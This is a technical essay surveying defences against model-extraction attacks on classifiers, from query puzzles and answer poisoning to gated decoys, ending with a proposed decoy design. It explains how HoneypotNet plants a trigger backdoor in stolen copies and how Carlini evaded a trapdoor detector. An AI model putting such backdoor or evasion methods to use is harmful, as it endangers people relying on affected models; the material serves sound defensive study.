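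Zakaria was writing about Anubis, a program that sets similar puzzles to keep automated crawlers off websites. Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* in August 2025 that one small cloud machine could solve the puzzles for 11,508 websites in about six minutes. A calibrated system would do better, because Anubis's puzzles don't get harder as a visitor makes more requests, and by default one solution gives a week's access. But a calibrated system would still have to use puzzles that honest customers can solve on slow devices, and an attacker with better software can solve those easily.

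An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. One account with a difference of 1,000 gets a next puzzle that takes about 1,760 times as long as the easiest one, while ten accounts with a difference of 100 each get puzzles that take only 2.1 times as long. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* suggests basing the difficulty on each query's own cost instead of the account's total, but leaves this for future work.

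In another of its tests, an attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of every picture sent a house-number model only those with the lowest cost. The queries took 254 seconds, compared with 219 without puzzles, and the copy reached 88.3% accuracy. An attacker who chose pictures at random needed almost three days and reached 92.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same method only halved the time. Few attackers would know the exact values, but the house-number result suggests that an attacker who could estimate them well might avoid most of the work.

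A higher price is harder to avoid than a puzzle, because neither better software nor extra accounts reduce it, unless the accounts come with free queries. An extra third of a cent per query adds $100 to an attack with 30,000 queries and $3.33 to the bill of a customer who sends 1,000. The owner also keeps the money, whereas a puzzle only uses up electricity. If customers object to a general increase, the owner could raise the price only for accounts with high privacy costs, but attackers could then avoid the increase by spreading their queries over several accounts, as they can with puzzles.

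### Redundant layers against attackers who solve for the weights

Some attackers try to calculate the real model's weights, the numbers inside the network, instead of training a copy on its answers. This is possible in principle for networks made of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As an input moves in a straight line, the model's output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, which abruptly changes the rate. The attacker finds each of these points by repeatedly halving an interval along the line, measures the rate on either side, and works out the neuron's weights from the difference.

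In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020) proposed adding false kinks by inserting a small network between two layers of the real model. They train this network to return its input almost unchanged. The attacker then has to work out which kinks belong to the original model. If the inserted network copied its input exactly, its kinks could fall outside the attacker's range or almost on top of the real ones. To prevent this, they train the network to add a fixed pattern of noise, and they restrict its bias terms so that it can't produce the noise just by shifting its output.

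They tested the idea on two classifiers of handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original or improved in all but two arrangements, where it fell by 1.0 and 2.5 points. They also altered 200 images to fool the original model and checked how many no longer fooled the protected one. The share ranged from 12% to 43%, which shows that the added layers moved some boundaries. They didn't run an extraction attack, so the results don't show how much longer an attacker would need to find the weights. An earlier paper, *MimosaNet* (2019), added deceptive neurons that left a network's answers unchanged, but its tests were also limited to toy problems and handwritten digits.

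Redundant layers offer almost no protection against an attacker who trains a copy, because they barely change the model's answers. According to Shafran and colleagues, recovering a model exactly also takes many more queries in practice than building a copy with good accuracy. Redundant layers are therefore worth considering only if an attacker would gain something from the exact weights that an accurate copy couldn't provide.

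## Decoys that spoil the copy or expose the attacker

Fake boundaries make the attacker use more queries. Other defences alter the model's answers to damage the copy or to leave a mark in it that the owner can recognise later. Most of them alter the answers to every query, including those from customers, so the owner has to keep the alterations small.

### Turning the copy's training in the wrong direction

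Each answer the attacker trains on moves the copy's weights a small step. In *Prediction Poisoning* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz alter the answer so that this step points as far as possible from the direction the unaltered answer would have given.

Let g_k be the step the weights would take if the answer named class k with certainty. An answer with probabilities y then produces the weighted sum

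step(y) = y_1 g_1 + y_2 g_2 + … + y_K g_K

and the service looks for altered probabilities ỹ that

maximise the angle between step(ỹ) and step(y), while |ỹ_1 − y_1| + … + |ỹ_K − y_K| ≤ ε

The owner sets the budget ε between 0 and 2. One class can gain only the probability that other classes lose, so the service can move up to ε/2 of the probability. If ε is below 1, a completely confident answer keeps its top class.

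As a shortcut, the service tries each class in turn, finds the one whose step points furthest from the true step, and mixes that class into the real answer until the budget runs out.

Suppose a copy has only two weights and three classes, with steps of (2, 1) for cat, (−1, 1) for dog and (−1, −2) for truck. The real answer is 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% truck, which gives a true step of (1.4, 0.7). The dog step points 108° away from this and the truck step 143° away, so the service picks truck. With a budget of 0.6, it mixes one part truck with two parts real answer and returns 53% cat, 7% dog and 40% truck. The new step is (0.6, −0.2), which is 45° off course. A customer still sees "cat" in first place, though with much less confidence. (The published pseudocode takes a maximum where the budget requires a minimum. A builder who followed it literally would return 100% truck.)

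The owner doesn't know the attacker's weights, so the service computes the steps on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from a stand-in with random weights. The defense needs one extra calculation per class, which slows responses when there are many classes. With 256 classes, the average response time rose from 5 to 816 milliseconds.

In tests, the attacker sent 50,000 photographs or images of characters from other collections. On handwritten digits, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the accuracy customers received by less than one point. On the 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and customers' accuracy fell by two points. Mixing in a random class instead of the chosen one did much less harm to the copy, so the direction of the alteration matters as well as its size.

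The attacker's most effective countermeasure was to ignore the probabilities and train only on the top class. On CIFAR-10, the resulting copy was still nine points less accurate than it would have been without the defence. A variant of the defence that never changes the top class gave almost no protection against this countermeasure.

### Solving for the alteration exactly

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaced the angle with a simpler objective. The owner chooses a direction z, and the service looks for the answer that pushes the copy's weights furthest along it:

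maximise step(ỹ) · z, within the same budget

Each class now has a fixed value, g_k · z. The best answer moves ε/2 of the probability to the class with the highest value, taking it first from the class with the lowest value, then from the next lowest. Mazeika and colleagues proved that no other answer within the budget does better. They call the method gradient redirection.

In the example, let z point opposite the true step, at (−1.4, −0.7). The values are −3.5 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 2.8 for truck. The service moves 0.3 of the probability from cat to truck and returns 50% cat, 10% dog and 40% truck, which gives a step of (0.5, −0.2). This step is 48° away from the true one, compared with 45° for prediction poisoning, which wasted some of its budget on lowering the probability of dog.

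The method is also faster because a single calculation gives the values for all classes. The bird classifier took 0.42 seconds to answer with this method, compared with 2.66 seconds with prediction poisoning on the same hardware.

When the service opposes each true step separately, the alterations for different queries can cancel out. The full defence therefore uses the same z, a vector of ones, for every query, which pushes all the copy's weights upwards. In the example, the values become 3 for cat, 0 for dog and −3 for truck, so the service returns 100% cat. An individual answer can still be correct, and even more confident than the real one, but thousands of small pushes in the same direction damage the copy.

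Mazeika and colleagues compared the method with prediction poisoning and with Adaptive Misinformation, the gated decoy of Kariyappa and Qureshi. The table gives the copy's accuracy when each defence lowered accuracy for customers by one point. "Matching photographs" are ImageNet pictures of the kinds of object the real model recognises.

| Real model | Attacker's queries | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | Prediction poisoning | Gradient redirection |
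|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Matching photographs | 91.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Matching photographs | 64.5% | 61.8% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 55.5% | 52.4% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| Birds | Matching photographs | 59.7% | 46.2% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
| Birds | Photographs of general objects | 58.7% | 35.3% | 44.6% | 42.1% |

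The gated decoy did best in the last row, where the queries looked least like the real model's training data. It did worst of the three on the CIFAR models, where the gate probably let many of the queries through. Altering every answer avoids relying on a gate, but none of these defences made the CIFAR-10 copy useless at this trade-off.

The comparison also overstates how well gradient redirection works, because its stand-in had trained on the attacker's own queries before the service answered any of them. A real service has to answer each query as it arrives. The defence was weaker when Mazeika and colleagues used an untrained stand-in.

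A decoy behind a gate could use either method with a much larger budget, because customers would get false answers only when the gate flagged them by mistake. But the decoy would still compute each false answer from the real one, so its answers would leak information about the real ones. In the worked example, both methods leave "cat" in first place.

MeCo, a defence introduced in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (2023), instead adds random noise to each query before the real model processes it. The owner trains the model to stay accurate despite the noise, and doesn't need to guess the copy's weights. The noise interferes with data-free extraction in particular, because it spoils the attacker's estimates of the real model's derivatives.

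### Training the service against a simulated attacker

Gradient redirection alters the answers of a finished model. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, instead train a replacement for the real model that should be hard to copy from the start. The replacement d minimises

average of L(real model, d) on training images − λ × average of L(copy, d) on altered training images

where the copy is the one that matches d most closely on the altered images. The first term keeps the service accurate for customers. The second rewards it for giving answers that even a well-trained copy fails to reproduce. The weight λ is small, between 0.001 and 0.1.

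Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Crop, flip, distort and recolour the training images to stand in for the attacker's queries.
2. Train a simulated copy for a few steps to match the service's answers on these images.
3. Update the service to reduce the combined loss, then return to step 2.

Cheng and colleagues train three such models with different architectures and average their probabilities. They chose different architectures because a copy did best when it had the same architecture as the original. The simulated copy in step 2 always shares the architecture of the model in training, so each model trains against a strong copy. Because of the averaging, every query runs through three networks.

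They tested the result against other defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two data-free attacks. One trained on soft labels and used 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100. The other, the hard-label method of Sanyal and colleagues, used 8 million for CIFAR-10 and 10 million for CIFAR-100. Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection had a budget of 1.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: customers | CIFAR-10: copy, soft labels | CIFAR-10: copy, hard labels | CIFAR-100: customers | CIFAR-100: copy, soft labels | CIFAR-100: copy, hard labels |
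|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 76.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| Prediction poisoning | 94.6% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 75.4% | 38.7% | 71.8% |
| Gradient redirection | 94.7% | 79.3% | 84.3% | 75.6% | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| MeCo | 94.2% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 75.4% | 29.6% | 59.3% |
| MISLEADER | 95.5% | 40.7% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

MISLEADER gave customers slightly better answers than the original model did, which is a common benefit of averaging several networks. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of the better of the attacker's two copies from 87.4% to 71.0%, while prediction poisoning and gradient redirection each lowered it by only three points. Those two defenses barely changed customers' accuracy, which suggests that they rarely changed the top class, the only output a hard-label attacker uses.

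MISLEADER also weakened attacks that used real pictures instead of generated ones. The copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.4% to 54.9%, compared with 68.5% under the ensemble of diverse models by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi. On handwritten digits, a copy made with real pictures still reached 40.4% accuracy, while one made by data-free extraction with 2 million queries reached only 11.8%, close to guessing.

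Like a gated decoy, MISLEADER depends on customers' inputs differing somehow from the attacker's. Cheng and colleagues present it as a defence that doesn't assume the attacker sends strange inputs, which is fair in the sense that it has no gate. But its training treats clean images as the customers' and altered ones as the attacker's. An honest customer's photograph may be tilted, badly lit or tightly cropped, much like the altered images on which the training rewards unpredictable answers. The accuracy figures for customers come from standard test images, so an owner should also measure accuracy on pictures with these faults.

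The paper's two theorems give little extra assurance. The first shows that the combined loss measured on a finite training set is close to its true average, if the attacker's and customers' queries come from the same distribution. The second gives an upper limit on how much a data-free copy's error can differ between generated and real images. This limit rises as the two kinds of image become less alike, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger error.

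### Planting a backdoor in the copy

A defence can also allow a good copy but plant a defect in it. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen class whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Here the trigger is a small square patch. On CIFAR images, which are 32 pixels wide, it measures 6 by 6 pixels and sits near the top left corner.

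Backdoors usually get into a model through training images that contain the trigger. The owner can't use this route, because the attacker chooses the images and the owner controls only the answers. HoneypotNet therefore replaces the real model's last layer, which turns features into class scores, with a new "honeypot layer", and trains that layer in 30 rounds of three steps:

1. Query the honeypot layer with ordinary public images and train a small simulated copy on its answers.
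2. Adjust the patch until the simulated copy gives the target class to images that carry it.
3. Retrain the honeypot layer to minimise L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + patch), target), where H is the service with its new layer and F is the original model.

The first term in step 3 keeps ordinary answers close to the original ones. The second makes the honeypot layer itself respond to the patch. Neural networks have natural weaknesses of this kind, and models trained for similar tasks often share them. The method strengthens one such weakness in the service. A copy that learns to match the service's answers on ordinary pictures acquires the weakness too, even though none of those pictures contains the patch.

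The simulated copy trained on images from a set of 5,000 captioned web pictures, while the attacker sent 30,000 ImageNet photographs, so the owner didn't need to guess which images the attacker would use. The next table gives results for the soft-label attack Knockoff Nets and a hard-label attack. The backdoor's success rate is the share of patched images that the copy assigned to the target class.

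| Real model | Its accuracy before the change | Soft-label copy, no defence | Soft-label copy, HoneypotNet | Backdoor success | Hard-label copy, HoneypotNet | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.6% | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% | 38.8% | 80.1% |
| Birds | 78.4% | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 256 kinds of object | 77.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

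Removing the probabilities did not stop the backdoor, although it had defeated prediction poisoning in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. The backdoor also carried over to copies with other architectures, but less consistently. On CIFAR-10, its success rate ranged from 51.7% to 97.2%, depending on the network the attacker trained.

The copies' high accuracy is only indirect evidence that the service remains useful to customers, though Wang and colleagues take it as proof. They report the altered service's own accuracy only in a graph for CIFAR-10, so a builder should measure it before deployment.

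HoneypotNet gives the owner evidence of copying. It doesn't hide the real model or waste the attacker's effort, since the copy loses at most about four points of accuracy in these tests. To check a suspect product, the owner submits pictures from other classes with the patch added and counts how many the product classifies as the target class. Wang and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10%. The rate was at most 2% for copies of the undefended models and between 52% and 93% for copies of the protected ones. The check works only if the owner can find the copy and query it, so it can't catch an attacker who uses the copy privately.

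A suspicious attacker might look for the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried a published detection method on copies from all four datasets, and it found little difference between images with and without the patch. They also used 500 or 1,000 clean images to try a method that removes the neurons responsible for a backdoor, but the patch kept working. Both methods date from 2023, and neither was designed to find this kind of patch.

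### The risk to people who use the copy

Wang and colleagues propose a second use for the patch, called a reverse attack. The owner adds it to inputs to make the copy err, hoping to embarrass the attacker into giving up the copy. But those errors would affect whoever relies on the copy. A clinic might buy a cheap eye-disease classifier without knowing that the seller had copied it. If the target class were "no disease", anyone who could add the patch to a scan could make the classifier miss the disease, which would harm patients who had no part in the dispute between the two companies.

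Keeping the patch secret limits this danger but doesn't remove it. The attacker, or a stranger who later gets the copy, can run the search in step 2 on it. The search might find the owner's patch or another one that works as well.

The owner's customers face the same danger, because the honeypot layer produces the answers they receive and step 3 trains that layer to respond to the patch. Someone who recovered the patch from a copy could therefore try it on the original service. Wang and colleagues argue that the backdoor adds no risk to the real model because only the honeypot layer contains it, but in the CIFAR-10 tests, patches larger than 6 by 6 pixels also began to fool the original model, even without that layer.

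An owner who mainly wants evidence could use a mark that affects a single image. Mazeika and colleagues used gradient redirection to make a copy give an abnormally high probability to a chosen label for one secret image. Such a mark would put almost nobody at risk, because it can't be added to other inputs. But their test assumed that the owner could see the copy's weights after every training step, which no real owner can. Until someone does this without that access, an owner who wants a mark has to accept the risks of a patch. Those risks are hard to justify for a medical or safety-critical model, even if the owner never plans to use the reverse attack.

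### Traps for attackers who want to fool the model

Some attackers, such as Papernot and colleagues, copy a model solely so they can find inputs that fool the original. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) use backdoors to defend against this kind of search. They plant weaknesses called trapdoors in the real model for the attacker to find.

The owner picks a pattern for each class to protect and trains the model to give that class whenever the pattern appears. An attacker who wants an image classified as, say, a truck uses an optimiser to look for the smallest change that achieves this. The trapdoor is an easier route than any natural weakness, so the optimiser tends to drift towards it. The altered image then produces internal features much like those of an image with the pattern. The detector measures this likeness for every input x:

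similarity = h(x) · s / (|h(x)| |s|)

Here h(x) is the list of features inside the network, and s, the signature, is the average of h(x) over images that contain the pattern. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input as an attack. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker may have the whole model, including its weights, but not the detector or the training data. If the detector becomes known, the owner has to plant new trapdoors.

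The original version had a reported score of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random attack above a random honest input, so guessing gives 0.5. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the score to 0.02 after two and a half hours of work. The detector caught none of his attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of honest inputs.

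In Carlini's first attempt, the usual search also penalised similarity, which brought the score down to 0.46. The stronger attack alternates between two kinds of step. While the model still classifies the image correctly, the search moves towards an error but removes the part of each step that would make the image easier to detect. Once the model misclassifies the image, the search aims only to lower the similarity. No pixel value changes by more than the original limit of 8/255.

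Keeping the signature secret didn't help. The defence works because ordinary attacks produce features close to the signature, so an attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images, average the resulting features and use the average in place of s to avoid the trapdoor.

Shan and colleagues responded with a version that compares only a random sample of neurons and adds other protections. Carlini didn't test it, but *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a successful attack on a version with randomly sampled neurons, using CIFAR-10 and the same limit on changes. The defence's designers confirmed that the altered images evaded their detector.

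*HoneyModels*, by Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), uses a similar method. The owner trains a model with an embedded watermark that attacks tend to add to their images, then checks images for that watermark. This detected 69.5% of the attackers who tried to fool a neural network. Like trapdoors, the method depends on the attacker not knowing what the owner checks for.

Both designs work only against attackers who optimise inputs against the model, so they would not detect someone who copies it with unaltered photographs. They might help against an attacker who first makes a copy and then uses it to design inputs that fool the original. The copy would have to learn the trap from the service's answers, as it does with HoneypotNet's patch, so that a search on the copy leads to a pattern the owner can recognise.

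## Combining the two goals in one decoy

The easiest way to hide a model is to answer every diverted query with a class picked at random. These answers leak nothing about the model, and the attacker still pays for them, but they do little further harm. The random labels cancel out over many similar pictures, so a copy learns to give each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, which takes hardly any capacity. Noise uses up more capacity if the attacker trains until the copy fits every label. Deep networks can memorise a training set even when a large share of its labels are random, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. But the attacker can avoid this by stopping training once accuracy on a few correctly labelled pictures no longer improves.

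Random answers also interfere less with what the copy learns from the real ones. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives conditions under which training with a robust loss, an objective designed to resist wrong labels, still produces the right classifier. With K classes, the share of wrong labels can be anything below 1 − 1/K if the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, but it must stay below one half if each class tends to get one particular wrong label. Suppose a gate diverts 60% of an attacker's cat pictures from a ten-class model. With random wrong answers, "cat" is still the most common label for those pictures, at 40%, and every other class gets less than 7%. If the decoy always calls cats trucks, "truck" becomes the most common label, at 60%. These limits are only a rough guide to gated decoys, because they assume that every picture of a class is equally likely to get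 a wrong label, while a gate picks out the unusual ones.

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) compares the two kinds of error for services that return a number. The attacker estimates each answer from the nearest queries. With independent noise and two input values, the squared error shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of queries, so four times as many queries halve it. Averaging doesn't help much when the answers are all wrong in the same direction, so if the errors stay correlated over many queries, the squared error shrinks only as n^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the correlation. At γ = 0.1, halving the squared error takes 1,024 times as many queries.

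To waste more than the attacker's query fees, a decoy therefore needs structure. It has to follow a rule that a copy can learn and that the real model doesn't follow. Real data is the easiest source of plausible structure, but anchors taken from it, like the ones Shafran and colleagues use, can put the decoy's boundaries close to the real ones.

| Property | To hide the real model | To waste the attacker's effort | A setting that serves both |
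|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to the true class | None | None, or learning the real task would also teach the copy most of the false one | Choose answers without using the real class |
| Structure | Unnecessary, and harmful if it follows the real classes | Necessary | Build the rule from unrelated data |
| Complexity | Makes little difference if the answers are independent | As high as a copy can still learn | Add regions until a test copy stops learning them |
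| Spread of confidence | Must not follow the real model's confidence on the same query | Must look like the real model's overall | Match the overall spread, not individual answers |
| Consistency | Essential if the answers depend at all on the real class | Essential | Same answer to the same query, and nearly always to similar ones |
| Share of queries diverted | As high as possible | High, though a few real answers may keep the attacker paying | As high as honest users can tolerate |

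A decoy has to answer consistently for similar queries as well as identical ones. *ADAGE* (2025) describes a defence that adds noise to the answers of graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers gained almost nothing with fewer than 200 repeats, but got a better copy with 1,000. Always giving the same answer to the same query would stop this attack, but not the smoothing attack mentioned in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which averages the answers to several altered versions of one input. A decoy that assigns the same class to a whole region of inputs withstands both kinds of averaging, except near the region's edges.

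### Four versions of the same decoy

Shafran and colleagues compared four versions of their decoy:

- one anchor per class, with the real class names
- one anchor per class, with one permutation of the names
- five anchors per class, all sharing one permutation
- five anchors per class, each with its own permutation

The team tested each version against five attackers. Two copied a CIFAR-10 model, one with photographs of house numbers and the other with data-free extraction. The other three copied the MNLI sentence-pair model, using random letters, random words or Wikipedia sentences. The team varied the gate's threshold from 75% to 99% and the attacker's prior knowledge from none of the training set to 50% of it, or 30% for data-free extraction.

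Shafran and colleagues published the results as graphs, without a table of values. The permutation had the largest effect. The version with five anchors and five permutations lowered the copies' accuracy the most, even for attackers with more prior knowledge.

Part of the permutation's effect probably came from the attacker's in-distribution pictures. The gates in these tests were strict, so they would have diverted many of these pictures, and the permutation turned them from correctly labelled training examples into mislabelled ones. A gate that diverts fewer honest users would also divert fewer of the attacker's in-distribution pictures, which should reduce the permutation's effect.

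The best test of the fake boundaries is to compare the two versions that have five anchors, because only their labels differ. Wasted effort may not explain the whole difference in their results, though, because adding permutations also reduces leakage.

### Why more permutations can leak less

Suppose the ten classes are equally common, a diverted picture is equally likely to be nearest to any of its class's five anchors, and the five permutations never give a class its own name or the same label twice. When the decoy returns "truck", the real class is equally likely to be any of five. For an attacker who knows the permutations but can't tell which anchor produced the answer, uncertainty falls from log2(10), or 3.32 bits, to log2(5), or 2.32 bits. The answer therefore leaks 1 bit, whereas with a single permutation it would leak all 3.32.

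For m such permutations of K classes, the general formula is log2(K/m). This reduction does not apply to an attacker who can tell the anchors apart, because each anchor has one fixed permutation that the attacker can reverse. The last column lists how many labelled pictures are enough for this attacker to work out the permutations. Nine pictures from different classes are enough for each permutation, because the tenth label follows from the other nine.

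| Permutations | Leakage if the attacker can't tell the anchors apart | Leakage if the attacker can | Labelled pictures that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 9 |
| 2 | 2.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 18 |
| 5 | 1.00 bit | 3.32 bits | 45 |
| 9 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 81 |

The two goals are therefore partly compatible. Each extra permutation can add fake boundaries and also make each answer less informative to an attacker who hasn't worked out where the anchors are. With nine permutations, the answers leak as little as a random wrong class would, but they still follow a rule that a copy can learn.

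Uneven clusters weaken this protection. If one anchor attracts 60% of each class's diverted pictures and the other four attract 10% each, the leakage rises from 1 bit to 1.55. An attacker may also be able to find the anchors, because Shafran and colleagues computed them with a public network, ResNet-34. Someone with a few hundred cat pictures could run the same network and clustering method and probably get similar groups. Only a decoy whose regions are unrelated to the real classes hides the real model from this attacker too.

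### How the threshold changes the copies

A decoy can do the most harm to attackers who have the least data of their own, because they gain the most from unrelated queries. Shafran and colleagues first measured this gain without a decoy, keeping the total number of queries equal to the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, unrelated queries improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% prior knowledge, but by no more than 1.4% for an attacker with 50% prior knowledge.

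The main experiment used the hybrid with five anchors and five permutations. The attackers sent whatever in-distribution data they had, along with additional queries. Data-free extraction used 20 million of these, and the other attacks used as many unrelated queries as the training set had examples. The gate used temperature 2 and thresholds of 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. As the threshold rose, the copies became less accurate, especially for attackers with little prior knowledge. Their accuracy approached that of a baseline copy trained only on the attacker's in-distribution data, and sometimes dropped below it. The decoy was less effective against random words and Wikipedia sentences, many of which passed the gate.

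Tests on indoor scenes, bird species and 256 kinds of object gave similar results. Without the decoy, adding ImageNet photographs helped attackers with little prior knowledge, especially on the scenes and objects. The decoy made the photographs less helpful, and attackers with more prior knowledge ended up with copies worse than the baseline.

Some of these thresholds would ruin the service. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) proposes a minimum standard that rules this out. A defence should lower the copy's accuracy by more percentage points than it lowers the accuracy customers get, since otherwise the owner could just as well deploy a worse model. At the 99% threshold, customers of the CIFAR-10 hybrid lost 93 points, which is more than any copy could lose, because guessing alone gets 10% right. At 95%, customers lost 35 points, so the copy would have to lose more than that. The 75% threshold,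 at which customers lost four points, is the only one of the four that an owner might seriously consider for this model.

The graphs show one baseline curve for all thresholds, which suggests that the undefended model labelled the baseline's data. If so, the copies that fell below the baseline could have done so because the gate diverted some of the attacker's in-distribution pictures, even if the unrelated queries did no harm. A second baseline, with the same pictures labelled by the hybrid, would separate the two effects. An attacker who keeps a few labelled pictures for testing can also notice that the extra answers made the copy worse and train again without them. A decoy can therefore remove the benefit of unrelated queries more reliably than it can push a copy below the baseline.

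### A decoy for a ten-class image classifier

The following design is for a service that sorts holiday photographs into ten classes, where a few silent errors do little harm. The owner has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 held-out ones. Some parts of the design have been tested in published work, but the removal of class directions in step 3 and the confidence rule in step 7 are untested proposals.

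1. Decide how many honest queries the gate may divert, say 5%. Both goals favour a higher figure, so the owner should fix this limit before designing anything else. For the CIFAR-10 model of Shafran and colleagues, a 90% threshold at temperature 1 diverted 4.7%. Set the threshold on held-out pictures, because models are usually more confident about pictures they trained on.

2. Improve the gate without exceeding that limit. One option is the agreement check of Thesia and Suthar, with each small model trained on a random sample of the data. Thesia and Suthar also allow splitting the data by class, but a model that has never seen a truck can't agree that a picture shows one, so honest truck pictures would score badly. Add the agreement score to the confidence, and choose a new threshold that still diverts 5% of honest queries. Tune the gate on one kind of unrelated picture and test it on another,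 since the attacker's choice is unknown.

3. Choose features that say little about the real classes. Run a large, mixed collection of unrelated photographs through ResNet-34, which describes each picture with 512 numbers. Then run the training pictures through it and average the features for each class. Ten averages differ along at most nine directions. Remove those directions from all features, so that the class averages coincide and no longer help to place a picture in one region or another. Remove another 50 directions at random as well. Otherwise an attacker who mapped the fake boundaries very precisely could find out which directions were missing, and so how the real classes differ.

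4. Group the unrelated photographs into 50 regions with k-means, and assign each class to five regions at random. A new query gets the class of the nearest region's centre. This gives as many regions as five anchors for each of ten classes, but their boundaries don't come from the real classes.

5. Measure leakage. Send the held-out pictures straight to the decoy, and apply the mutual-information formula to the real model's class and the region number. Using the region number instead of the answer gives the leakage to an attacker who can tell the regions apart. With 10,000 pictures, chance alone produces about 0.03 bits. Aim for less than 0.15 bits, the leakage of a random wrong class, and redraw any region that holds mostly one real class. Repeat the test on pictures that fail the gate, because the averages removed in step 3 may not describe unusual pictures well.

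6. Check that the false task is worth learning. Send the decoy several sets of likely attack queries, and split crowded regions if one answer makes up more than about 20% of any set. Then train a copy on the decoy's answers and see whether it predicts new ones better than always guessing the most common class. If it does so easily, double the number of regions and try again. Stop before the boundaries become too complex for the copy to learn.

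7. Give the answers a believable confidence. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 model had a median confidence above 99.999%, so a decoy that was usually 60% sure would stand out. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could keep only the most confident answers, and suggest making the two spreads identical by softening the real model's probabilities or sharpening the decoy's. Sharpening the decoy's is better for customers, because it leaves the real answers unchanged.

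The decoy can base its confidence on how much nearer the query is to the chosen centre than to the nearest centre with a different class. It ranks this gap among the gaps for a sample of diverted queries, then returns the logit margin (the lead of the top class over the runner-up) that has the same rank among real answers. In Ullah and Khojasteh's model, the margin was 3.9 at the tenth percentile, 14.4 at the median and 21.0 at the ninetieth. The ranking should include only real answers that pass the gate, because if the gate never passes a real answer below 90% confidence, an attacker could recognise a decoy answer of 70% as fake. However, the decoy jumps from one confident class to another at a fake boundary, which an attacker who probes closely might notice.

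8. Make every answer depend only on the picture. Steps 4 and 7 already do this, as neither uses random draws once the regions are in place. The same picture always gets the same answer, and small changes rarely move it to another region. Delay the real model's answers so that they take as long as the decoy's.

9. Train copies with and without the decoy, giving the attacker between 0% and 5% of the training data, and compare them with copies trained on that data alone. Keep the decoy only if it takes clearly more accuracy from the copies than from customers.

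An attacker who downloads ResNet-34 and reconstructs the regions could predict the decoy's answers and discard them. The decoy would then no longer waste the attacker's training effort, but its answers would still reveal almost nothing about the real classes.

If the decoy harms honest users too much, the owner should first give up the goal of wasting the attacker's effort. Only that goal requires false answers that look plausible. An open refusal also hides the real class and doesn't mislead customers, though it gives the attacker a hint. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) describes a defence designed without that goal. Its three objectives are accuracy for honest users, uninformative answers to out-of-distribution queries and low compute use.

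The owner should give up misleading the attacker before giving up hiding, which Shafran and colleagues also rank as the more important goal. If even the refusals are too frequent, the owner has to lower the confidence threshold. On their CIFAR-10 model, lowering it from 90% to 75% at temperature 1 would roughly halve the share of honest queries diverted, but every unrelated picture with a confidence between those two values would again get the real model's answer.

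## Testing the decoy against an attacker who expects it

Most published tests of decoys use an attacker who trains on every answer. Real attackers can read the same papers as the builder, so testers should assume that the attacker knows how the gate and the decoy work and lacks only the training data and any secret keys. Such an attacker will try to identify the false answers and train on the rest. Shafran and colleagues point out that a clever attacker would do this, but they didn't test one.

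### How a decoy gives itself away

The simplest way to spot a decoy answer is by its confidence, since any answer below the gate's threshold must come from the decoy. Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed giving real and decoy answers the same distribution of confidence, but they didn't test this. They also argued that an attacker who filters by confidence would need far more queries, because the decoy answers most of them. That is a weak deterrent where queries are cheap. If one query in twenty gets a real answer, an attacker needs a million queries to collect 50,000 real answers, which would have cost $100 at Amazon's old price.

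Matching the spreads can create a different clue. If the threshold is 90% and the decoy imitates only answers that pass, the service never returns a confidence below 90%. The CIFAR-10 model of Shafran and colleagues returned a confidence below 90% for 4.7% of ordinary test pictures. An attacker who sent 100 such pictures to that model undefended would expect about five answers below 90%, and would get none only 0.8% of the time. An attacker who gets none can therefore infer that the service has a decoy, but not which answers are false.

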